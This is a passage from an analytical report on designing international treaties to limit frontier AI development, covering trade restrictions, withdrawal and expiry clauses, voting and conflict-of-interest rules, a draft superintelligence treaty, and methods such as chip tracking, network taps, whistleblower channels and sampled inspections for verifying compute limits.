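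A trade limit also makes one state's refusal to join less harmful, because a state outside the treaty has more trouble buying the equipment it needs to exploit other states' restraint. This approach suits advanced AI chips because they have few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips.

Including Taiwan would also be legally difficult, because most governments do not recognise it as a state and China would object if it joined a treaty as one. Negotiators would need a special arrangement, like the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear plants.

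If a treaty restricts trade with states that stay out, those states may retaliate or build their own industry. The restrictions can also violate World Trade Organization rules against treating members unequally, unless a government can rely on an exception such as national security. They also punish poor countries that stay out because they lack lawyers as harshly as countries that want to cheat. The Montreal Protocol reduced this unfairness by letting its parties trade with outsiders that could show they were complying with its limits. An AI treaty could do the same for states that accepted inspections without joining.

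### Withdrawal and expiry

Most arms control treaties let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. No court has to agree, so the main restraint is the notice period.

| Treaty | Notice a party must give | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | North Korea, in 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States, which left in 2002 |
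| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
| Landmine treaty | 6 months, longer during a war | Five European states, from 2025 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 12 months, longer during a war | None |
| Paris climate agreement | 1 year | United States, twice |

A notice period gives other governments time to bargain with the state that wants to leave. In 1993, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT one day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 it claimed that only one day of notice remained and left almost at once, though many governments do not recognise the withdrawal. A treaty should therefore require a state that suspends its withdrawal to start a new notice period if it later decides to leave.

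*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper presented at a machine learning workshop in July, considers how an AI agreement should end. It assumes that the NATO states and China have agreed to cap training computation, while some less advanced states remain outside the agreement. None of the treaties it surveys sets criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly cover what happens if a party wants to leave early.

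Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the cap by four standards: whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether similar treaties have used them successfully. A fixed expiry date is clear and familiar but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Expert agreement that safeguards work would track the danger better, but governments might not accept the experts' conclusion. Finke also considers relaxing the cap after a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause one.

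Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out what would make further development safe. If the parties cannot agree on its proposals by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

The four-month notice period for withdrawal is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a large data centre has taken about four months, so a party that gave notice when building began could respond in time. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about 28 per cent had a shorter notice period. But four months leaves diplomats little time to persuade the departing state to stay, and a party can prepare its own data centres before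 it gives notice.

If the agreement ends after five years unless every party agrees to extend it, one party can end it by rejecting every proposal. If the cap instead continued until every party agreed to relax it, a state that was behind could hold the leader back indefinitely. Finke mentions letting a designated group of parties approve the next phase, which would reduce both risks as long as no single member of that group had a veto.

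Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state could develop advanced AI, partly because the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, was relatively successful. But any one of that treaty's five parties could end it for all of them. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired two years later. A clause that lets one state leave while the others stay bound is much safer.

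### Limits on one leader's power to withdraw

A treaty can set a notice period for withdrawal, but who may give that notice depends on domestic law. In the United States, presidents have usually given notice on their own. When Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who has the power to end treaties. In 2023 Congress passed a law that bars a president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has ruled on whether that law is constitutional.

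Such a limit worked in South Africa. In October 2016 the government gave notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court. In February 2017 a South African court ruled that the executive could not do this without parliament's approval, and the government revoked the notice before it took effect. The court had time to act because the notice period was one year. With four months' notice, the withdrawal would have taken effect around the time of the ruling.

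A domestic limit also makes it harder to leave a treaty that has become harmful, for example because a rival is cheating. It might make legislators more reluctant to approve the treaty. It restrains only leaders whose courts and legislatures can overrule them, so it would bind the United States to an AI treaty more tightly than it would bind China. American negotiators could reasonably ask for something in return, such as stronger inspections.

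### Ballots, private interests and terms of office

Governments usually vote openly in treaty bodies, so citizens can see how their representatives voted, and so can foreign governments and bribers. A secret ballot makes threats and payments for votes harder to enforce, including the scheme for bribing a committee described earlier. But it also stops a government from checking whether its delegate followed instructions.

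It can be hard to tell who would benefit from secret voting. In 2006 Japan, which critics accused of buying votes with aid, proposed secret ballots in the International Whaling Commission, but the commission rejected the proposal by 33 votes to 30. Secret ballots would have made it harder to confirm that a state had voted as promised, but would also have protected Japan's supporters from criticism by environmental groups.

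An AI treaty body could use both open votes and secret ballots. Votes on what states must do should be open because the results affect citizens and legislatures. Secret ballots make more sense for choosing or dismissing officials and for approving an inspection of a powerful member, because small states have most to fear from retaliation in those votes. A secret ballot gives no protection if the result is unanimous, since everyone then knows how each state voted.

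Parties could also require delegates and senior officials to disclose investments, outside income, paid travel and job offers from AI and chip companies. Colleagues could then give less weight to advice from a delegate with a conflict of interest, and journalists could compare declarations with votes. Disclosure will not expose someone who takes a bribe and lies about it. It may also discourage experts with past industry links, whom small delegations need. Governments choose their own delegates and would resist letting an outside body reject them, so publishing conflicts of interest is more realistic than barring delegates who have them. For the treaty body's own staff, a ban on working for regulated companies for a year or two after leaving would make it harder for companies to influence them with job offers, but it would also make recruitment harder.

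Officials who run inspections also need protection against dismissal, as the removal of José Bustani showed. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court serves a single nine-year term and so never has to seek reappointment. Member states can remove the prosecutor only for serious misconduct, a serious breach of duty or inability to do the job, and they vote by secret ballot. The drawback is that a mediocre prosecutor may stay for all nine years. Long terms also do not help if one large contributor can leave the organisation short of money by withholding funds, so a treaty might cap any state's share of the budget.

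### The draft superintelligence treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It*, avoids several of these vetoes. It would create an agency with a 15-member executive council, on which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats but no veto. The other ten members would serve two-year terms. A majority of the council could approve a short-notice inspection, so the five permanent members could not block one by themselves. The inspected state would still have to approve the individual inspectors.

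The council would try to reach consensus on technical changes, such as lowering the limit on training computation. If it failed within 24 hours, it would vote by simple majority. This keeps some pressure on members to compromise without giving any of them a veto. In an emergency, the agency's director-general could change the limits alone for 30 days. This would allow a quick response to new training methods, but it would also make the director-general a valuable target for bribes or threats.

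The director-general would be easier to remove than Bustani was. The council could recall the director-general by a two-thirds vote, and the draft does not require misconduct. A quorum is ten members, so if the rule means two-thirds of those voting, seven states could dismiss the director-general at a thinly attended meeting. The director-general would also have a reason to please council members, because the four-year term can be renewed once. Council members on two-year terms would be likely targets for the kind of aid that Kuziemko and Werker found going to temporary members of the Security Council.

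Amendments to the main text would need every party's acceptance. This requirement matters less than in the Council of Europe's AI convention, because the treaty's own council could change thresholds and technical definitions without an amendment. But the voting rules would be very hard to correct.

Under the draft, parties to the treaty would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside it. They could sell those states other advanced chips only with the agency's authorisation. The draft counts chips made with a manufacturing process from around 2011 as advanced, so this rule could affect many ordinary electronics. These restrictions would put strong pressure on states to join, but they would also give a large excluded state a strong incentive to build its own supply chain.

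A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. In principle, this would prevent a member from joining to receive chips and then leaving with them. But a major power that had decided to leave might refuse to comply, and the prospect of having to dismantle its data centres could deter a major power from joining.

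Parties could also take "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes, against anyone who appeared to be building superintelligence. A single state could decide that the evidence was good enough and act, and the council would review the decision afterwards. One government could therefore start an attack on its own, even though the draft makes it hard for one government to block an inspection. Requiring council approval in advance would remove that danger but could delay an urgent response.

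The draft has no article on entry into force. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty without such a rule takes effect only when every state that negotiated it has agreed to be bound, unless those states arrange otherwise. The draft is an illustration by people who say they are not experts in international law, and real negotiators would probably notice the gap. If they missed it, any state that took part in the talks could keep the treaty from taking effect by never ratifying it.

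## Verification that does not depend on one official

Voting rules can keep one government from blocking an inspection or a response, but they do little good if the evidence never reaches the people who vote. Someone has to collect it, someone else has to interpret it, and the head of an agency has to report it. A treaty is safer if none of them alone can suppress evidence of a suspected breach.

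### A breach from evidence to response

The evidence in North Korea's first dispute with the IAEA came from inspectors, laboratories and American satellites. In May 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear site, and the laboratory results suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions, so it probably had more than it had declared. Satellite photographs also showed two nearby sites that looked like undeclared stores of nuclear waste. Samples from those sites could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made.

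Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asked to inspect both sites in February 1993, and North Korea refused. The 35 governments on the agency's Board of Governors saw the photographs at a closed meeting and gave North Korea a month to let the inspectors in. Instead, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to find North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and refer the case to the Security Council. The council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. In 1994 the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the plutonium programme and postpone the waste-site inspections, which never took place.

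The technical work succeeded because the laboratory results and the photographs came from different organisations and supported the same conclusion. Even so, a few people could have stopped the case. The US government could have kept its photographs secret, and Blix could have accepted the refusal and gone on negotiating. At the last stage, China alone could stop it, because it opposed sanctions and could veto them.

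An AI arms control treaty would involve similar stages. For example, a prohibited training run might cause monitors at a data centre to record far more traffic between chips than the declared work should produce.

| Stage | Who could suppress the matter | A second route |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | The host government, by refusing entry, or the company that runs the monitors | Other kinds of evidence, such as power records or staff reports |
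| Passing it on | The office that receives alarms, by filing this one as a fault | Copies that go at once to offices in several countries |
| Reaching a finding | The head of the inspectorate, by delaying or softening the report | A fixed deadline, and a right for analysts to attach a dissent |
| Referring it to governments | The chair of the governing body, or any member under a consensus rule | Automatic referral after a set time |
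| Responding | A state with a veto, or leaders who want to protect other talks | Measures that the treaty lets each party take separately |

If the second routes deliver every raw alarm to five offices, one of them may well leak it before anyone has checked whether a sensor was broken. One compromise would be to seal the copies and let the recipients open them on a set date unless the inspectorate has already reported.

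### Chip records and inspections

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check that a state's declared uses of large computing clusters are accurate and that it has no undeclared ones. Inspectors have failed at the second task before. Until the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA checked declared nuclear material at Iraq's Tuwaitha complex while a secret programme ran in other buildings at the same site.

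*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes finding undeclared computing by tracking chips rather than searching for hidden data centres, because few companies make advanced AI chips and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites. Inspectors would record chips at the factory or count them where they are now, then use cameras and later visits to check that they stay at their recorded locations. Records from cloud companies could help, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that owners who run chips on their own premises do not go through a cloud company.

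An inventory has to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose manufacturers have sold a million chips and inspectors can find 95 per cent of them. At the chip speed and utilisation assumed in the earlier declaration example, the missing 50,000 chips could carry out 10²⁵ operations in about six days. Most of them may be broken or misrecorded, but inspectors can't tell that from the inventory alone.

A chip's location can also be checked remotely. In a ping-based system, a server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and several servers together can narrow down its position. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, examined the idea for American export controls in September 2026. Its paper, *Tracking AI Chips*,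 concludes that a central ping system, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most practical method. CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

Officials have had trouble finding out whether chip makers can track their chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March 2026 that the tracking requirements in a proposed American law were potentially unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the law, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply but never put it in writing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

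### Monitors in and around the hardware

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to find out what a chip is computing, which its location doesn't show. Security features inside the chip could keep a log of its work. This gives the most detail, but both sides would have to trust the manufacturer, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. A network tap, a device attached to the cables between chips, could copy the traffic and compare it with the declared work. Sensors could measure something simpler, such as electricity use. Taps and some sensors can go onto existing equipment.

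Sensors work best when inspectors also sample the declared work. The operator declares what each group of chips was doing, and the inspectors rerun a few randomly chosen pieces of that work on computers they trust. If the results match, the declarations are probably true. The inspectors then use the power readings to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place. If an operator declared 60 days of work but the cluster drew enough power for 90, the operator would have to explain the other 30.

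### Satellites and other national means

States can also gather evidence without the host's consent. Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, along with its power lines and cooling equipment, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, therefore see such methods as a way to learn broadly what another state is doing. Intelligence agencies can learn more by intercepting messages or recruiting insiders, but a government may be unwilling to show other parties how it got the information.

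The 1972 treaty on missile defences forbade each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of checking compliance, and an AI treaty could include the same ban. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, proposes a permanent international network that would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services. Small states without satellites or large intelligence agencies would gain most from such a network, because they would no longer have to rely on what a larger power chose to tell them.

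### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal breaches that technical monitoring misses. Inspectors can interview engineers separately and compare their answers, and treaty rules can protect staff who report a breach. Baker and colleagues consider these methods simple and almost ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are.

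Suppose each person involved in a secret training run has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 50 people, the chance that at least one reports it is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and with 200 it is 87 per cent. The real chance could be much lower, because a government would keep the group small and pick people it trusted, and because people tend to stay silent when they see none of their colleagues speak up.

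Whistleblowers can face extreme personal risk. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, described its weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel had never joined the NPT, so he exposed no treaty breach, but an engineer who revealed a secret government AI project could expect similar treatment. Reporting such a project to a foreign inspectorate would count as espionage in many countries.

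A treaty could require every party to make it legal for staff to report a breach to named recipients. Staff should be able to choose among several recipients in different countries, because a single hotline is an obvious place to plant an informer. The treaty body could also help whistleblowers and their families if they have to leave home. None of this would protect someone whose government ignored its promise. A rival intelligence service or an employee with a grudge could also file a false report, so inspectors should treat a whistleblower's account as a reason to look at a site, not as proof of a breach.

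### How soon states could use these methods

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues estimated which kinds of agreement were already verifiable by states and which could become so after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer AI chips | Yes, if the supplier can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
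| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. They estimate that a limit on training should become verifiable well before a rule on weapons, because weapons move around and armed forces keep the details secret. The November understanding between Trump and Xi would therefore be among the hardest to check.

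Scher and Thiergart concluded that governments could start physical inspections of data centres immediately if the host agreed, but that most other methods need years of research. One exception is a version of a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks what it does. They thought engineers could design and test one in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues also say that personnel-based methods could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until research advances.

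The agreement among these studies is weaker confirmation than it looks because some of the same people worked on more than one of them. Scher and Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, both contributed to the report by Harack and colleagues, as did Onni Aarne, who has written separately on hardware guarantees. The field is small, and a shared assumption could mislead everyone in it. Baker and colleagues published their study as a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, also say in the more recent *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

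Nobody has measured the cost of a full system. In a June 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya, an engineer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that the added equipment should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, those limits are $1 billion and $100 million. He also wants installation to take weeks or months. These targets describe what governments might accept, and no supplier has offered such equipment at that price.

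### Prototypes in 2026

Engineers have begun to build parts of such a system. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested whether inspectors could tell training from ordinary use by measuring only how much data passes between groups of chips. Copies of a model must keep exchanging corrections to its parameters during training, but they need to exchange almost no data when answering customers' questions.

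They estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes for each parameter, the corrections come to 1.34 terabytes, and a group of chips both sends and receives that amount at every training step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic is

2 × 1.34 × 10¹² bytes / 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes a second

A group of 72 chips that answers questions at 10,000 tokens a second per chip, with two bytes for each token, needs only

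72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes a second

Training therefore produces almost 200,000 times as much traffic. If a treaty limited each group to one million bytes a second, sending the corrections for a single step would take more than two weeks.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran their test on four chips in two linked servers. Ordinary training produced one to three billion bytes of traffic a second, while answering text questions averaged about 10,000. A training method designed to communicate much less cut total traffic roughly a hundredfold, but its occasional bursts still stood out clearly. Generating images came closest to causing a false alarm, with peaks at about 70 per cent of the limit.

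The prototype is far from a working inspection system. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could have falsified the readings. Large data centres use far more chips and run more varied work, and some newer ways of improving a model involve little traffic of this kind. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge these limits and recommend tests on realistic equipment.

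Two engineering groups, Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026, have built physical prototypes of network taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a conference paper from June 2026, describes a gateway that would record everything entering or leaving a cluster. The design covers only known data centres, so finding hidden ones would require other methods. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya, lists unresolved engineering questions, including whether the optical signal stays strong enough after a tap splits it and whether factories could make enough taps in time. He suggests a first pilot at a site used only to answer users' requests.

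### What independence is worth

Because every method can fail, the studies recommend using several at once. Suppose that chip records would reveal a particular breach with probability 0.5, hardware monitors with probability 0.4 and a whistleblower with probability 0.3. If they fail independently, all three miss the breach with probability

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

so at least one detects it with probability 0.79. None of the three is impressive alone.

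Now suppose all three send their reports to one office, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has bribed, threatened or replaced its director. The probability that the breach is exposed is then 0.9 × 0.79 = 0.71. The chance that it stays hidden rises from 21 to 29 per cent, an increase of more than a third.

The office becomes a greater obstacle the longer a breach lasts. If the breach lasts three years and each channel has an independent chance of detecting it each year, the probability that at least one channel detects it rises to 99 per cent. But a director under someone's control will probably remain so, which means the chance that governments hear about the breach cannot exceed 90 per cent, however long it continues.

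A treaty body with money for one improvement could add a fourth channel that detects the breach with probability 0.3, which would raise the overall probability from 0.71 to 0.77. It could instead, probably for less money, open a second office in another country to receive the same reports. If each office independently has a 10 per cent chance of being under outside control, both would be compromised only 1 per cent of the time, and the overall probability would rise to 0.78.

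Channels that look separate may depend on the same supplier. Suppose that the chip records and the hardware monitors both run on one company's software, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of a flaw that disables them together. Only the whistleblower is left in that case, and the chance of detection is

0.8 × 0.79 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69

even before the reports reach any office. If they then go through the single office, it falls to 0.62.

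American chip tracking is moving towards this kind of dependence. At the end of November 2026 Nvidia said it would make some overseas cloud companies use Fleet Intelligence, its own software for checking which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Chip Security Act, a bill Foster supports, would also require chip makers to report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia would then sell the chips, write the tracking software and decide when a customer looked suspicious. To avoid this conflict of interest, CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers.

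Verification checks that share a funder or a source can fail together. If one government pays for both the inspectorate's laboratory and its satellite analysis, a single budget decision can stop both. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies circulated many reports that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Most of the detail came from one Iraqi informant, who later admitted that he had made it up. Analysts who count reports should first check how many separate sources they came from.

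### Inspection without giving away secrets

Drug companies' fears for their trade secrets helped weaken the 2001 biological weapons protocol, and AI companies have similar reasons to resist inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem through managed access, which lets a plant cover equipment, switch off computer screens or limit which samples inspectors analyse. The plant must then try to answer the inspectors' questions another way.

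Software can do something similar for AI. Cankaya's design relies on hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes its hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. Network taps would record what the chips do and give the inspectors only hashes of those records. The operator would keep the records. Later the inspectors could choose some hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching records inside a sealed room, where computers with no outside connection would check them. The inspectors would leave with the answer to a question agreed in advance, such as whether a declared model produced the recorded output.

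Checking a random sample of the records keeps this manageable. If 1 per cent of the records hide prohibited work, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, whether the data centre keeps a million records or a billion. This holds only if the taps recorded everything, so Cankaya also wants guards or cameras to watch the cabling.

According to an article in Lawfare, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated part of this approach by showing how several organisations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on one another's private data without revealing the data. All three wanted the demonstration to succeed, so it does not show that the method would work against a government trying to steal or hide a model.

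Harack and colleagues would put the checking computers in a neutral data centre that both sides have verified. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing of this kind "a tall order". If there were only one such centre, its host country could halt verification by cutting off power or refusing visas, so two centres in different countries would be safer.

### Equipment that neither side trusts alone

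The inspected state may fear that verification equipment is a spying device, and the inspecting state may fear that the host has tampered with it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose several ways for rivals to deal with these fears.

Engineers from both sides could design a device together and justify every choice to one another, which would make it hard for either side to hide a weakness in it. Britain and Norway did something like this from 2007, when they developed a detector that could examine a nuclear warhead and show only a green or red light. But they were allies, and rivals would find it harder.

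If rivals could not collaborate that closely, each could build its own processor to the same specification, and every signal would pass through both. The device would lock if the processors produced different results. Neither side could cheat without the other's processor detecting it, and countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as the two blocs weren't colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplicating parts might raise the added cost from, say, 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. But this design works like a consensus rule, because either side's processor can stop the machine. A treaty would need to specify what happens when a device locks and who may restart it.

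Cankaya would have each side attach a recorder made in its own country to the same cable and compare the results. The sides would share no digital parts, so only simple components, such as the splitter that divides the signal, would need joint inspection.

Both sides also need to know that the finished devices match the design. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors take a small random sample from production, test how the devices behave and photograph their circuits. If inspectors sample a share p of all devices and n of them are compromised, the chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device is

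1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one device in 1,000 is sampled and 1,000 are compromised, the chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device is 63 per cent. If only 100 are compromised, it is under 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore good at deterring large-scale tampering, which a secret training run would need, but poor at finding a handful of altered devices. Aarne and Petrie note that a handful could be enough for some violations, such as stealing a model, so guards and cameras remain necessary. They also propose assigning devices to customers and testing laboratories at random, so that nobody could arrange for a bad batch to reach a particular buyer.

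### Reports that officials can use

Most officials who act on a verification finding will not be able to judge the evidence themselves, and vague wording makes the problem worse. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had overseen the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, although they had all agreed on the wording.

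American intelligence agencies now attach number ranges to such words, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. A treaty inspectorate could write in the same way:

> This site likely (55 to 80 per cent) carried out an undeclared training run in March. Power records and one employee's account support this, but chip records do not. A faulty meter could explain the power records but not the employee's account. A visit within two weeks would probably settle the question.

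A finance minister could understand a report that states odds without knowing how a power meter works, and anyone who wants to dismiss the report has a specific figure to dispute. If analysts disagree, each group should state its own figure, because an average would hide the disagreement. The odds can be wrong, so an inspectorate should publish how often its past estimates turned out to be right, though it may take many years to build up enough cases for that.

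### Bribed inspectors and false alarms

More channels and better reports reduce the influence of any one inspector, but they can't make inspectors honest. Cankaya suggests that the inspected state insist on teams with varied backgrounds whose members watch one another. Such teams would also help the inspecting side, since a company would have to bribe several people from different countries.

Inspectorates can also limit how long staff serve, so that nobody has time to grow close to a host government. The OPCW limits most of its staff to seven years, and AMC Insights says that it is already losing expertise because of this rule. Losing experienced staff would do more harm to an AI inspectorate, which would have to keep rewriting its procedures. The article notes that chemical inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. A longer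 term with a strict ban on later jobs at inspected companies may be a better compromise.

Adding channels also adds false alarms. Suppose inspectors check 100 sites, two of which are in breach of the rules. The three channels described above together have a 79 per cent chance of detecting each breach, and each channel has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm at a compliant site.

| When inspectors act | Breaches found, on average | Honest sites accused, on average |
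|---|---|---|
| When any channel raises an alarm | 1.6 of 2 | 14 of 98 |
| When at least two channels do | 0.7 of 2 | 0.7 of 98 |

If a single alarm were enough for an accusation, about nine in ten accusations would be wrong, and honest governments would soon stop cooperating. But the treaty body would miss most breaches if it waited for two channels to agree before responding. A single alarm should therefore lead only to a small, private step, such as a request for records, and the inspectorate should make public accusations only when different kinds of evidence agree.

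Cankaya also warns that a mismatch in the data can come from a software error or a failing chip as easily as from cheating, and that a state caught cheating can claim its equipment malfunctioned. He wants the parties to learn in advance how often faults occur and to agree on steps for clearly establishing whether a mismatch was an error or deliberate. Nobody has yet written such a procedure for AI. It would also have to cover cases where an honest operator cannot explain a fault.

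### From finding to decision

Governments may choose not to act on a clear finding of a breach because they consider it too small to matter, want to protect a trade negotiation or prefer a quiet correction to a public quarrel. These can all be reasonable judgements. A treaty can make it harder to do nothing without saying so by requiring the governing body to vote within a fixed period and publish its reasons. It can also treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach in itself, as Baker and colleagues note nuclear inspectors may do. North Korea's case shows that such a rule can establish that a state broke the treaty but doesn't determine what happens next.

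Hardware could make the response automatic, for instance if AI chips needed a regularly renewed licence to keep working. Foster plans to propose operating licences for advanced chips in the United States. Under a treaty, whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's data centres, and so could an attacker who took control of the issuer. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

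Delays in detecting and responding to a breach may become more dangerous the longer an agreement lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. As computing power grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the level at which everyone else has stopped. Suppose a cheater would need 16 months when the pause begins, and that this time halves every year. After two years, the cheater would need only four months. If the inspectors, the governing body and the governments together needed five months to detect the breach and respond, they would be too late.

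In one of Gan's examples, the two rivals have reason to keep to the pause for just under 19 months. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the general result is a reason for negotiators to shorten the response time on a fixed schedule or lower the limit on computing power as the pause goes on.

The United States and China have done little to prepare for such decisions. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the incident channel they agreed to set up in September 2026 was not working by mid-November, and that communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. If one of those officials had received a warning and withheld it, no procedure would have required that anyone else be told.
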